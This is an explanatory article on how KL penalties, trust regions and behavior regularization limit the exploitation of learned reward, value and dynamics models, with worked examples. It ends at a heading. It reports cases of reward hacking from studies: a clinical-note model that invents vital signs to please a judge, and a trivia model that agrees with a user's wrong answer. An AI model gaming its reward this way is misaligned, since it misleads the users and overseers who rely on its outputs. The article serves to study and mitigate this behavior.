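# How KL penalties and behavior regularization limit the exploitation of learned proxies

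## Background: a proxy, a reference policy and a penalty for leaving it

KL penalties and behavior regularization are training techniques that keep a machine-learning system close to a reference, which may be an earlier version of the system or the behavior recorded in a dataset. Engineers use them when they cannot directly optimize what they want and have to optimize a learned estimate of it. The estimate tends to be accurate for familiar behavior but poor for unfamiliar behavior, and a system can score well by exploiting its errors. Keeping the system near the reference limits this exploitation. The techniques are used in robot control, in learning from logged data and in training chatbots on human preferences, often under different names.

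The common setting is reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent that observes the state of its environment and picks an action by a rule called the policy, while a reward function assigns a number to that action in that state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this scheme to language models, with the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the model's probabilities over responses as the policy. Many methods for language models also treat each prompt as independent of the others, so the interaction ends after one response and its reward.

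The true reward, the one the designers have in mind, is usually unavailable during training. For example, having a physician judge every draft note would be ideal but far too expensive. Training therefore uses a cheaper substitute, called the proxy.

### Three learned proxies

A reward model is a proxy for human judgment. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a scoring function r to their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), and fitting means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues describe, r is often a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by a single numerical output. Only differences in score affect the fit, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The comparisons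 constrain r only on the kinds of response that annotators saw, and the network extrapolates scores for other kinds.

A value function estimates the total reward that will follow from a state, or from taking a given action in a state. Many algorithms learn it partly from its own output. The training target for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where Q is the current estimate and γ is a factor below one that shrinks later rewards. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this is hazardous when the data are fixed. The maximum is taken over all actions, including ones that nobody took in that state. If Q overrates one of these, the maximum selects it, and the inflated value enters the target for the previous state. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) also describes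 how errors start in actions with little data and propagate through learning.

A dynamics model is a learned proxy for the environment. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, so an agent can practice or plan without using the real robot. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with the true dynamics across the space of states and actions. The model matched them well near its training data and less well farther away. An agent trained in the model can learn behavior that earns a high return there but a lower one on the real robot.

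### Why optimization leads away from the data

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt. The typical one has probability 0.909, a good one 0.09, and an exploiting one, which the reward model overrates, 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The proxy gives them 0, 1 and 4, so it is right about the first two responses and 9 points too high on the third.

An engineer who checks this proxy on the chatbot's own output will probably be satisfied. The average proxy reward is 0.09 × 1 + 0.001 × 4 = 0.094, and the average true reward is 0.09 × 1 − 0.001 × 5 = 0.085. A random sample of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no exploiting response. However, optimization ranks responses by proxy reward, regardless of how rare they were before. The policy with the highest proxy reward gives the exploiting response every time, for a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward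 of −5.

A learned proxy's errors are larger where data are thin, and maximizing its score selects for upward errors, because an overrated outcome scores higher than an equally good one that the proxy rates correctly. Another problem is harder to avoid. Improving on the reference policy means producing some outcomes more often than it did, and the outcomes with the most room to become more frequent are the ones on which it supplied the least data.

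*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with a small language model that wrote clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations. A second model judged the notes for completeness. It gave credit for documented vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. The researchers first tried to correct the judge by revising its instructions using eight notes from the writing model before this training, each with a reference score. Only 1.6% of that model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so eight notes were unlikely to expose the fault. After 128 training updates against the revised judge, the share was 19.8%, and quality had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the eight notes came instead from a distribution weighted toward rare outputs that the judge might be overrating, the share ended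 at 1.0%. A larger language model supplied the reference scores because physician review was not available at that scale.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a very accurate dynamics model can be exploitable in a strict sense. It calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, following an earlier definition of reward hacking. Suppose that a set of policies includes some policy and all small adjustments to it. Then any two models that do not rank the whole set identically are exploitable on it, except in degenerate cases where every policy has the same value. The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and training may not find it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error per step is at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event),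 the gap in value between the two reversed policies cannot exceed roughly 100δ in both models when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This limit rises to roughly 10,000δ at γ = 0.99, so small errors can matter much more over long horizons.

### KL divergence and its direction

If a proxy is reliable near the reference policy, the natural remedy is to measure distance from that policy and charge for it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write π for the policy under training and π₀ for the reference policy. Then

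KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an outcome has become. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under the trained policy, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. If π₀ gives the exploiting response 0.1% of the time, a chatbot that never gives it has KL(π‖π₀) = log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats. KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, because π₀ sometimes gives a response that π never does. KL(π‖π₀), known as reverse KL, penalizes the trained policy for doing what the reference rarely does and lets it drop old behavior with little penalty. Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), penalizes it for dropping anything the reference does. *Future-KL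 Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the standard terms, mode-seeking for reverse KL and mode-covering for forward KL, and reports that reverse KL worked better in its experiments on mathematical reasoning. Reverse KL is the natural choice for limiting exploitation, since the worry is about new behavior.

However, even reverse KL is a rather weak penalty, because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. If a policy always gives a response that had probability 0.001 under the reference policy, its KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For a response that had probability one in a million, the divergence is only twice as large.

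### The exponential tilt

A KL penalty enters the training objective as a subtraction:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here r is the proxy reward, the expectation is over responses drawn from π, and the penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. A larger β keeps π closer to the reference policy.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from nothing more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of the results. Dividing by Z gives a new probability distribution,

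q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging, r(y) = β · log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. Put that into the objective in place of r. The first term of J becomes β times the average of log[q/π₀], plus β · log Z, and the penalty subtracts β times the average of log[π/π₀]. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the unique best policy. This requires only that Z be finite, which always holds if there are finitely many outcomes or if the reward has an upper limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus, by adding a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative to zero and solving for π.

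Researchers call q an exponential tilt of the reference policy. Dymetman traces the formula for q through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

Under this formula, an outcome that the reference policy never produces stays at probability zero. Two outcomes with equal proxy reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, and each additional β of proxy reward for one multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.72. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different optimum for forward KL, proportional to π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant above the highest proxy reward. Neither formula includes the true reward.

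### The same objective as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give another interpretation of the rearranged objective, in which the reference policy is a prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favor of outcome y, and the tilt q is the posterior. Training π to maximize J moves it toward this posterior, because maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖q).

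Korbak and colleagues wanted a penalty mainly to prevent what they called distribution collapse. Maximizing reward alone concentrates all probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They argued that a language model should remain a varied source of text. Liu and colleagues give the other common rationale, which is that without the penalty the policy may drift from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A designer with a perfect reward function would still want some penalty under the first rationale but not under the second.

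The Bayesian reading helps distinguish a bad target distribution from an optimizer's failure to reach the target. A faulty proxy causes the first problem, and better optimization then makes the result worse. Bayesian updating does not protect against false evidence, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, as limits of the method, that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can learn to exploit its adversarial examples.

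### The three responses under a penalty

The chatbot with three responses shows how much turns on β. At β = 2 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1 for the typical response, exp(0.5) = 1.649 for the good one and exp(2) = 7.389 for the exploiting one. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.909, 0.1484 and 0.0074, which sum to Z = 1.0648. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.8537, 0.1394 and 0.0069. Expected true reward is therefore 0.1394 × 1 − 0.0069 × 5, or about 0.105, up from 0.085. The KL divergence is

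0.8537 · log(0.8537/0.909) + 0.1394 · log(0.1394/0.09) + 0.0069 · log(0.0069/0.001) ≈ 0.02 nats.

Halving β squares every multiplier. At β = 1, the multipliers for the good and exploiting responses are 2.718 and 54.6, and Z = 1.208. At β = 0.5, they are 7.389 and 2,981, and Z = 4.555.

| Policy | Typical | Good | Exploiting | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
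| Reference | 0.909 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.854 | 0.139 | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | 0.752 | 0.202 | 0.045 | 0.383 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.654 | 2.76 | −3.1 | 4.0 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while true reward rises a little and then collapses. True reward collapses because the tilt multiplies the odds of the exploiting response relative to the good one by exp(3/β). Those odds start at 1 to 90 and rise to 1 to 20 at β = 2 and 4.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. In Bayesian terms, the exploiting response has prior odds of 1 to 909 relative to the typical response, but at β = 0.5 the evidence favors it by a factor of 2,981, which outweighs the prior.

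True reward is highest when β is about 2.2, and below about 1.4 the trained chatbot is worse than the one it started from. The proxy column alone is not enough to find either value. Even the best β achieves little, because a policy that always gave the good response would earn a true reward of 1. The penalty depends only on how far each response's probability has moved from its old value, so it holds back the good response along with the exploiting one.

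Dandapanthula and colleagues carried out nearly the same calculation on a real model. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and the researchers restricted it to two responses, the correct answer and the user's. Before the tilt, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. With only two responses, the researchers could compute the exponential tilt exactly, and at a penalty coefficient of 0.25 (they write it as its inverse, 4) the error rate rose to 37.7%. They used no optimizer, so the exploitation of the judge came from the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem. Real training only approximates the tilt and may stop well short of it, so there is reason for caution in applying these numbers to full-scale systems.

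### Penalty, hard cap and adaptive penalty

A designer can also cap the divergence directly, maximizing proxy reward subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε for some chosen ε. Bista writes the constraint of some offline methods in this form, with a general distance D in place of KL. When a KL cap binds, the solution is typically again an exponential tilt, with β set to the value that makes the divergence equal ε. For the three responses, a cap of 0.02 nats gives almost exactly the row for β = 2.

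For a fixed proxy, the penalty and the cap pick from the same family of policies, but they respond differently when the proxy changes. Suppose the reward model had overrated the exploiting response even more, scoring it 40 instead of 4. Under a penalty with β = 2, the multiplier is now exp(20), nearly half a billion, and the chatbot gives the exploiting response practically every time. The divergence rises to 6.9 nats, and the penalty subtracts only about 14 points from a reward of 40. Under a cap of 0.02 nats, the exploiting response cannot exceed a probability of about 1.2%, whatever its score. The penalty fixes how much each nat of divergence subtracts from the reward, but it doesn't limit the total divergence. Its effect also depends on the scale of the proxy reward, since doubling every proxy reward changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving β.

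An adaptive penalty is a compromise between a fixed penalty and a cap. The engineer sets a target divergence, measures the actual KL during training, and raises β when the KL is above the target or lowers it when the KL is below. Each update uses an ordinary penalty, but over many updates the divergence settles near the target, as it would under a cap. It can still overshoot for a while, which a strictly enforced cap would not allow.

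### What closeness guarantees

None of this yet explains why a small KL divergence should keep the proxy honest. For a proxy whose error has a known limit, there is a short argument. Let the error be proxy reward minus true reward, and suppose that it always lies between −B and B. Moving a given amount of probability from one set of outcomes to another can change the average error by at most 2B times that amount. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the amount of probability moved (the total variation distance) to sqrt(KL/2). Multiplying the two gives

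shift in average error ≤ 2B · sqrt(KL/2) = B · sqrt(2 · KL).

If training raises the average proxy reward by more than this, the true reward must have gone up as well.

The guarantee holds but is often weak. In the example, the errors are 0, 0 and 9. Subtracting a constant from every error does not affect the shift in their average, so we can subtract 4.5 from each and take B = 4.5. At β = 2, the bound allows the average error to grow by 0.92, but it actually grows by 0.053. The true reward improves, but the bound cannot guarantee this because the proxy reward rises by only 0.073. Above a KL divergence of 2 nats, the bound adds no information, because an average of values between −B and B can never shift by more than 2B.

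Dandapanthula and colleagues use more information to give a sharper bound on the loss from tilting by the proxy instead of the true reward, with both policies judged by true reward minus the KL penalty. When the error's variance is measured on the reference policy's output, their bound is that variance multiplied by 1/(2β) and by the largest density ratio among the tilts between the two policies. For the three responses, the variance is only 0.081 because the exploiting response is rare. At β = 2, the largest density ratio is 6.9 and the bound is 0.14, compared with an actual loss of 0.05. At β = 0.5, the ratio is 654 and the bound is 53, even though the proxy is just as accurate on ordinary output. Average accuracy under the reference policy is therefore useful only if no outcome has become hundreds of times more likely. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so penalizing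 it limits the ratio only loosely. Penalties on χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself, limit it more tightly.

The argument from Pinsker's inequality depends entirely on B, the bound on the error. Most reward models have no built-in limit on their output, and a designer who has never seen the worst error cannot quantify it. If the error is unbounded, B is infinite and the inequality allows a shift of any size, however small the divergence.

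## Trust regions in control with a learned dynamics model

A reward model scores a finished response, but a dynamics model must also make predictions from its own earlier predictions. To look ten steps ahead, a planner (a program that searches for a good sequence of actions) feeds the first predicted state back into the model to get the second, and repeats this until it reaches the tenth. If each one-step prediction can be off by 1% in total variation, a simulated trajectory can diverge from the real one with a probability of 1% at every step, or as much as 63% over 100 steps. This compounding error occurs even when nobody is optimizing anything.

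A planner that searches for the highest predicted return tends to pick action sequences that succeed only inside the model, a problem called model exploitation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this problem combines with accumulating error. A planner that follows the model's gradients produces something like an adversarial input, which drives the simulation into states that are rare or absent in the training data. Small errors then accumulate as the simulation continues.

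### Exploitation in a reactor and a running robot

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on a standard benchmark, a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a neural network to predict the reactor's behavior, using data from conventional controllers that pursued randomly chosen targets. They then ran a gradient-based planner with the goal of raising production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The planner changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and its pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit.

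They penalized the planner for unfamiliar trajectories. To do this, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise from its training examples, and trained it on short stretches of past trajectories. It changes a familiar stretch very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the planner subtracts the squared size of the change from the predicted return. In theory, the ideal correction points toward more probable data, and the penalty pulls the plan in the same direction.

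The researchers tested the penalty on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three dynamics models and five episodes per model. The gradient-based optimizer Adam earned an average return of 12,796 with the penalty, but failed completely without it and drove the simulator into unstable states. The penalty also improved the return of the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate plans and repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the best ones, from 10,955 to 12,967. That gain is smaller than the spread of about 3,000 in each result, so the evidence from Adam is much stronger. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the planners stayed near the data anyway and the penalty had no noticeable effect. Exploitation was worst with an efficient optimizer and many joints to control.

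The penalty is itself a learned network, so a planner could exploit its errors too. Boney and colleagues raise this objection and argue that a denoising autoencoder is harder to exploit because it learns the direction toward familiar data rather than a probability for each trajectory. Their results are consistent with this argument, but a few simulated tasks are not enough to confirm it. They also point out that their penalty covers states, whereas a KL penalty on the policy covers only the choice of actions. A policy can reach unfamiliar states even when its actions are fairly ordinary.

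### Limiting each update

A trust region limits how far one update may move a policy or plan from the previous one. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, wanted such a limit because a policy chosen purely for its return in a sample tends to abandon states where, by chance, the agent had tried only bad actions. Their algorithm, REPS, maximizes expected reward while keeping the new policy's distribution over states and actions within a KL divergence of ε from the observed distribution q(s, a). The limit therefore covers the states that the policy visits as well as its actions. The solution is another exponential tilt:

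π(a|s) ∝ q(s, a) · exp(δ(s, a)/η).

Here δ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The parameter η plays the role of β, and ε determines its value, as with any hard cap. REPS can work directly from samples without a dynamics model. In simulated table tennis, it learned to choose among prepared strokes. Its results depended heavily on the starting policy. A policy that initially succeeded about 24% of the time could get stuck at about 39%, while a better start led to success rates of up to 59%.

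Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, limited the change in whole trajectories, specifically to keep a learned model valid. Each round of their method begins by running the current controller on the system itself. From these runs, the algorithm fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step and computes the controller that would be best under those models. The linear models hold only near the recorded trajectories, and an unrestricted update would soon take the system into unstable, costly states. The algorithm therefore requires

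KL(p‖p̂) ≤ ε,

where p and p̂ are the new and previous distributions over trajectories. Both use the same fitted dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel in the density ratio and only the action probabilities remain. The constraint turns into an extra cost, −log p̂(u|x), for taking action u in state x, which is high for actions that the previous controller rarely took. After the update, the algorithm collects new runs and fits the linear models again. It can also shrink or enlarge ε by comparing the improvement that the old models predicted with an estimate from the new data. Finally, it trains a neural network to imitate the resulting controllers. In simulation, the method learned to insert a peg into a hole, swim and walk.

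Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) applied trust regions to large neural-network policies. Both originally learned from real experience, without a dynamics model. They estimate the benefit of a new policy by reweighting the old policy's samples with density ratios, and this estimate becomes unreliable as the ratios move away from one. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that TRPO limits the average KL divergence between successive policies and checks the limit with a line search. PPO instead clips the density ratio, so raising a good action's probability beyond a set band does not improve the objective further.

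Theory guarantees steady improvement if the largest KL divergence in any state is limited. TRPO limits only the average across states, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. PPO's success is also rather weak evidence for clipping. Otto and colleagues cite experiments in which implementation details such as reward scaling compensated for removing the clipping.

### A moving reference and fresh data

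In all these methods the reference moves, because each update starts from the previous result. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, 2017) describes how REPS usually starts with a deliberately broad policy and slowly narrows it to an almost deterministic one. A fixed reference would have stopped the narrowing well before the policy reached that point.

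The chatbot with three responses shows the danger of moving the reference while the proxy stays the same. One update at β = 2 raises the true reward to 0.105, as before. A second update, with the new policy as its reference, multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/2) again. The two factors combine to exp(r), which gives the same policy as a single update at β = 1, and the true reward drops to −0.02. Four updates give the policy for β = 0.5, with a true reward of −3.1. In general, n updates at β have the same effect as one at β/n. The same arithmetic applies when engineers reset the reference of a language model without correcting its reward model.

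Fresh data can break this sequence. After the first update, the chatbot gives the exploiting response about seven times in 1,000, up from once. Annotators who judged a new sample would probably see it, and a refitted reward model would stop favoring it. Control has an advantage here because a robot that tries a plan observes the true next state without a human judge. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes such a loop. Engineers run the trained planner in the real environment, add its trajectories, including failures, to the model's training data, and retrain both the model and the planner.

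A fixed reference limits the total distance from the original data. If the reference moves, it limits only the distance covered between updates, so it controls exploitation only if new measurements arrive before many small updates add up to a large shift.

### What an ensemble added to the trust region

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) tested a trust region inside a learned simulator. Their method, ME-TRPO, alternates between collecting real data, fitting dynamics models and using TRPO to improve a policy on trajectories generated by those models. They evaluated it on six simulated bodies: Swimmer, Snake, Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. In each round they collected 3,000 time steps of real data, or 6,000 for Humanoid. Each TRPO update used 50,000 model-generated time steps and a KL limit of 0.01 nats.

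With only one dynamics model, the trust region did not prevent exploitation. On Swimmer, the policy's predicted performance rose during each round of optimization while its real performance fell. A likely reason is that TRPO only limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, and no new real data are collected until the round ends. A round ended only after the policy had failed a validation check for 25 updates. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the mean action, so 25 steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction would end 6.25 nats from the policy that collected the data.

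ME-TRPO replaces the single model with an ensemble of networks that are trained on the same data but start from different weights and see the examples in a different order. At each simulated step, the algorithm picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy that exploits one network's error will often fail under the others. After every five updates, the algorithm checks that more than 70% of the networks predict an improvement. Performance kept rising as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on Half-Cheetah and Ant. The full method matched leading model-free algorithms with about a hundredth as much real data.

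Two variations help explain the result. When the researchers used the average or median of the networks' predictions, the policy again overfitted on Half-Cheetah, as one might expect, since an average is itself a single model with fixed errors. They also tried stopping each round according to the policy's real performance. This did worse than the ensemble because it was too cautious, and the agent explored too little to train a good model. Some exploitation may be useful if the agent then collects data on the states where it happened.

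### Stable updates and accurate predictions

These experiments separate two possible effects of a KL constraint. It can keep updates numerically stable, so that noisy estimates from a limited sample do not cause harmful changes to the policy. It can also keep the policy where the learned model is accurate. Kurutach and colleagues found that, even with a single model, TRPO learned more steadily and reached better final results than backpropagating through the model. The constraint evidently stabilized updates well, but preventing exploitation of the model required an ensemble.

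*Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust region for only the first job. It studies model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner searches for a sequence of actions, executes the first action and then plans again from the resulting state. The paper's planner draws candidate sequences from a Gaussian distribution, weights each by exp(−cost/η) and fits a new Gaussian to the weighted sample. A limit on the KL divergence between successive Gaussians determines η, which engineers would otherwise set by hand or by a rule of thumb. The planner is given the dynamics, so there is no learned model to exploit.

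For that purpose the trust region worked well. In a task of backing a truck and trailer into position, it reached a lower cost in three iterations than conventional updates did in ten. On a cart-pole task with 100 samples and five iterations, the best limit was 2 nats. Larger steps were too aggressive, and smaller ones needed more iterations. That limit reflects a trade-off between noisy sampling and slow progress, and is unrelated to where a model might be accurate. If this planner used a learned model, several steps of 2 nats could carry the plan far from the training data, even though each step stayed within the limit.

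### A bound on the loss from exploitation

For the second job, theory offers an explicit guarantee. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a lower bound on the real return of a policy, η[π], from its return in the learned model, η̂[π]:

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − C, where C = 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ).

The model error ε_m is the expected total variation between predicted and true transitions on states that the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where it is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation in any state between the action distributions of the new policy and the data-collecting policy. The maximum reward per step is r_max, and γ is the discount factor. If the new policy's return in the model exceeds the old policy's real return by more than C, its real return must also be higher than the old policy's.

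The first denominator is squared because errors compound. An error of ε per step can grow to tε by step t, and summing t·γᵗ over all steps gives γ/(1−γ)². The term ε_π has a factor of 2 because the proof accounts for the change of policy twice. Model error is known only on the old policy's data, so the proof first compares the new policy's real return with the old policy's real return, then compares the old policy's real return with the new policy's return in the model.

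Now let both errors be 0.01 and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the first term is 5.4 and the second 0.4, so C = 5.8, while the highest possible return is 10. The bound is then of limited use, because once the current policy earns more than 4.2, it cannot certify an improvement, however well a new policy does in the model. At γ = 0.99, the terms are 594 and 4, so C = 598, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound then guarantees only that the real return is above some large negative number, which we already knew because the rewards are never negative.

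A tighter trust region would not fix this. Even if the policy did not change at all (ε_π = 0), the model error alone would contribute 198 to C. Both errors would have to fall below about 0.0017 to bring C under 100. Practical trust regions are also much wider than the one assumed here. ME-TRPO allows a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per update, which permits a total variation of up to 0.07 by Pinsker's inequality. With that shift and the same model error, C would be about 30 even at γ = 0.9.

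Janner and colleagues recognized that their analysis was too pessimistic to justify using a model. They measured how prediction error actually grew as a policy moved away from the one that collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. Their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), limits how long the policy can run inside the model rather than constraining the policy itself. It starts many short simulations from states recorded in the real environment.

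On the Ant task, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match its model-free counterpart's performance at 3 million. On Hopper, one-step simulations kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were still accurate but produced worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Returns in the Hopper model correlated closely with real returns. Across the tasks, the models tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would lead them to overestimate. Short simulations keep the policy near real states, which partly substitutes for keeping its actions near the old ones.

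### Constraints in recent planners

Several recent systems keep the planner's search close to the actions an existing policy would choose. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that corrects a robot's existing policy during deployment by sampling candidate actions from a distribution centered on the policy's choice. The candidates have to vary enough to include a useful correction, but implausible ones take the dynamics model outside its training data, where it makes errors that the planner can exploit.

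Centering the candidates mainly protects the start of the search. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that the model's average error on a planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions. As the planner narrows its search toward high predicted returns, the candidates come from a different distribution, so the bound no longer applies directly.

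Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, constrained a different part of the system. In their setup, a planner gathers all the real data, while a separate learned policy supplies the value estimate at the end of each plan. The planner rarely takes the actions this policy favors, so new data don't correct the value errors for those actions. On one humanoid running task, the value estimates were 2,159% too high. The researchers added a KL constraint that keeps the learned policy close to the planner's past behavior. They left the planner unconstrained because they expected a constraint to harm exploration. They report large gains over TD-MPC2, which lacks this constraint, particularly on humanoid bodies with 61 controllable joints. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this constraint and changes how the system trains and uses its value estimates.

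### Penalties for uncertainty

A policy's closeness to the reference policy is only an indirect sign that the learned model is accurate for it. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) criticizes return bounds that depend on a reference policy for this reason. If the model were almost perfect, an ideal algorithm would search among all policies, but a closeness term would still keep the search near the reference policy.

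MOPO and MOReL, two 2020 algorithms for learning from a fixed dataset, penalize the model's estimated uncertainty instead. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the estimated prediction error from every simulated reward. MOReL ends a simulation with a large penalty when the predictions of an ensemble of models differ by more than a set threshold. Suppose a robot's data cover only walking, but its model also predicts slow jogging well. A closeness penalty would discourage jogging because the robot never did it, while an uncertainty penalty would barely affect it, provided that the ensemble's predictions agree.

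The weakness of this approach is that networks trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, make this criticism of uncertainty penalties for models that generate video, since such models can be confident far from their data. Their main planner uses the exponential tilt of an estimated behavior policy, with predicted utility as the proxy. They bound its regret, the utility lost by not taking the best action, by

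ε · ‖w* − w‖ + E[û(best action) − û(planner's choice)].

Here ε is the model's error on the training distribution, û is predicted utility, and w* and w are the density ratios of the best planner and the actual one, relative to the behavior policy. Holding the planner close to the data keeps w small but may increase the second term, the predicted utility the planner gives up by staying close.

Because the best planner is unknown, Kim and colleagues compare their planner with each fixed action and trust a decision only if no action might beat it by more than a set tolerance. In simulated tabletop pushing, average regret was 0.06 for decisions that passed this test and 0.38 for the others. The realism of the generated video did not identify the good decisions. Their full method also had 10–25% lower regret than the best rule that scored actions pessimistically. However, the method combines the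 test with reweighted training, extra simulation and new data, so this result doesn't show that closeness caused the improvement.

If the behavior policy never took the best action, w* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however small ε is. Reweighting the data cannot help, because the data contains no examples of that action. Kim and colleagues execute the missing actions and retrain the model on the results, which is impossible with only a fixed dataset.

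## Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only a fixed dataset. Each record contains a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Hospitals and recommendation services have years of such logs, and letting an untrained policy experiment on patients or customers would be risky or expensive. The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy, and offline methods use it as their reference. The proxy is usually a learned value function Q.

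### How value errors grow

The maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), includes untried actions, so overestimates carry over from one update to the next. Suppose all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero, and each state offers ten actions. At every update, each action's estimate has a fresh random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Although each error averages zero, the largest of the ten averages 1.54. With γ = 0.99, the first update raises the targets to 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.5. The second adds another 1.54 before discounting, which gives about 3.0. The bias b reaches about 97 after 100 updates and stops growing when b = 0.99·(b + 1.54), which gives b = 0.99·1.54/0.01, or about 152.

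The bias does harm because in practice it is uneven. A bias of 152 on every action would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but errors are larger for actions that the data lack, so the policy learns to prefer those actions and the states that lead to them. Restricting the maximum to actions in the data greatly reduces the bias. If only three of the ten actions occur in the data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias falls to about 8.

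Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on the simulated one-legged robot Hopper. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and the same growing dataset, but only one agent's actions were added to the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. An agent that acts will try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates when the results disappoint, while an agent that learns only from another's data never gets this correction. Expert data did not help either, because the agent soon moved away from the expert's actions and its value estimates diverged.

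More data of the same kind may not correct overestimated values, because missing actions seem to matter more than the size of the dataset. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), on expert data for the Half-Cheetah runner. SAC's real returns were negative while its value estimates were large and positive, and more samples did not close the gap. Yet ordinary algorithms often did well on data from a completely random policy, which tries every action.

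### Support and density

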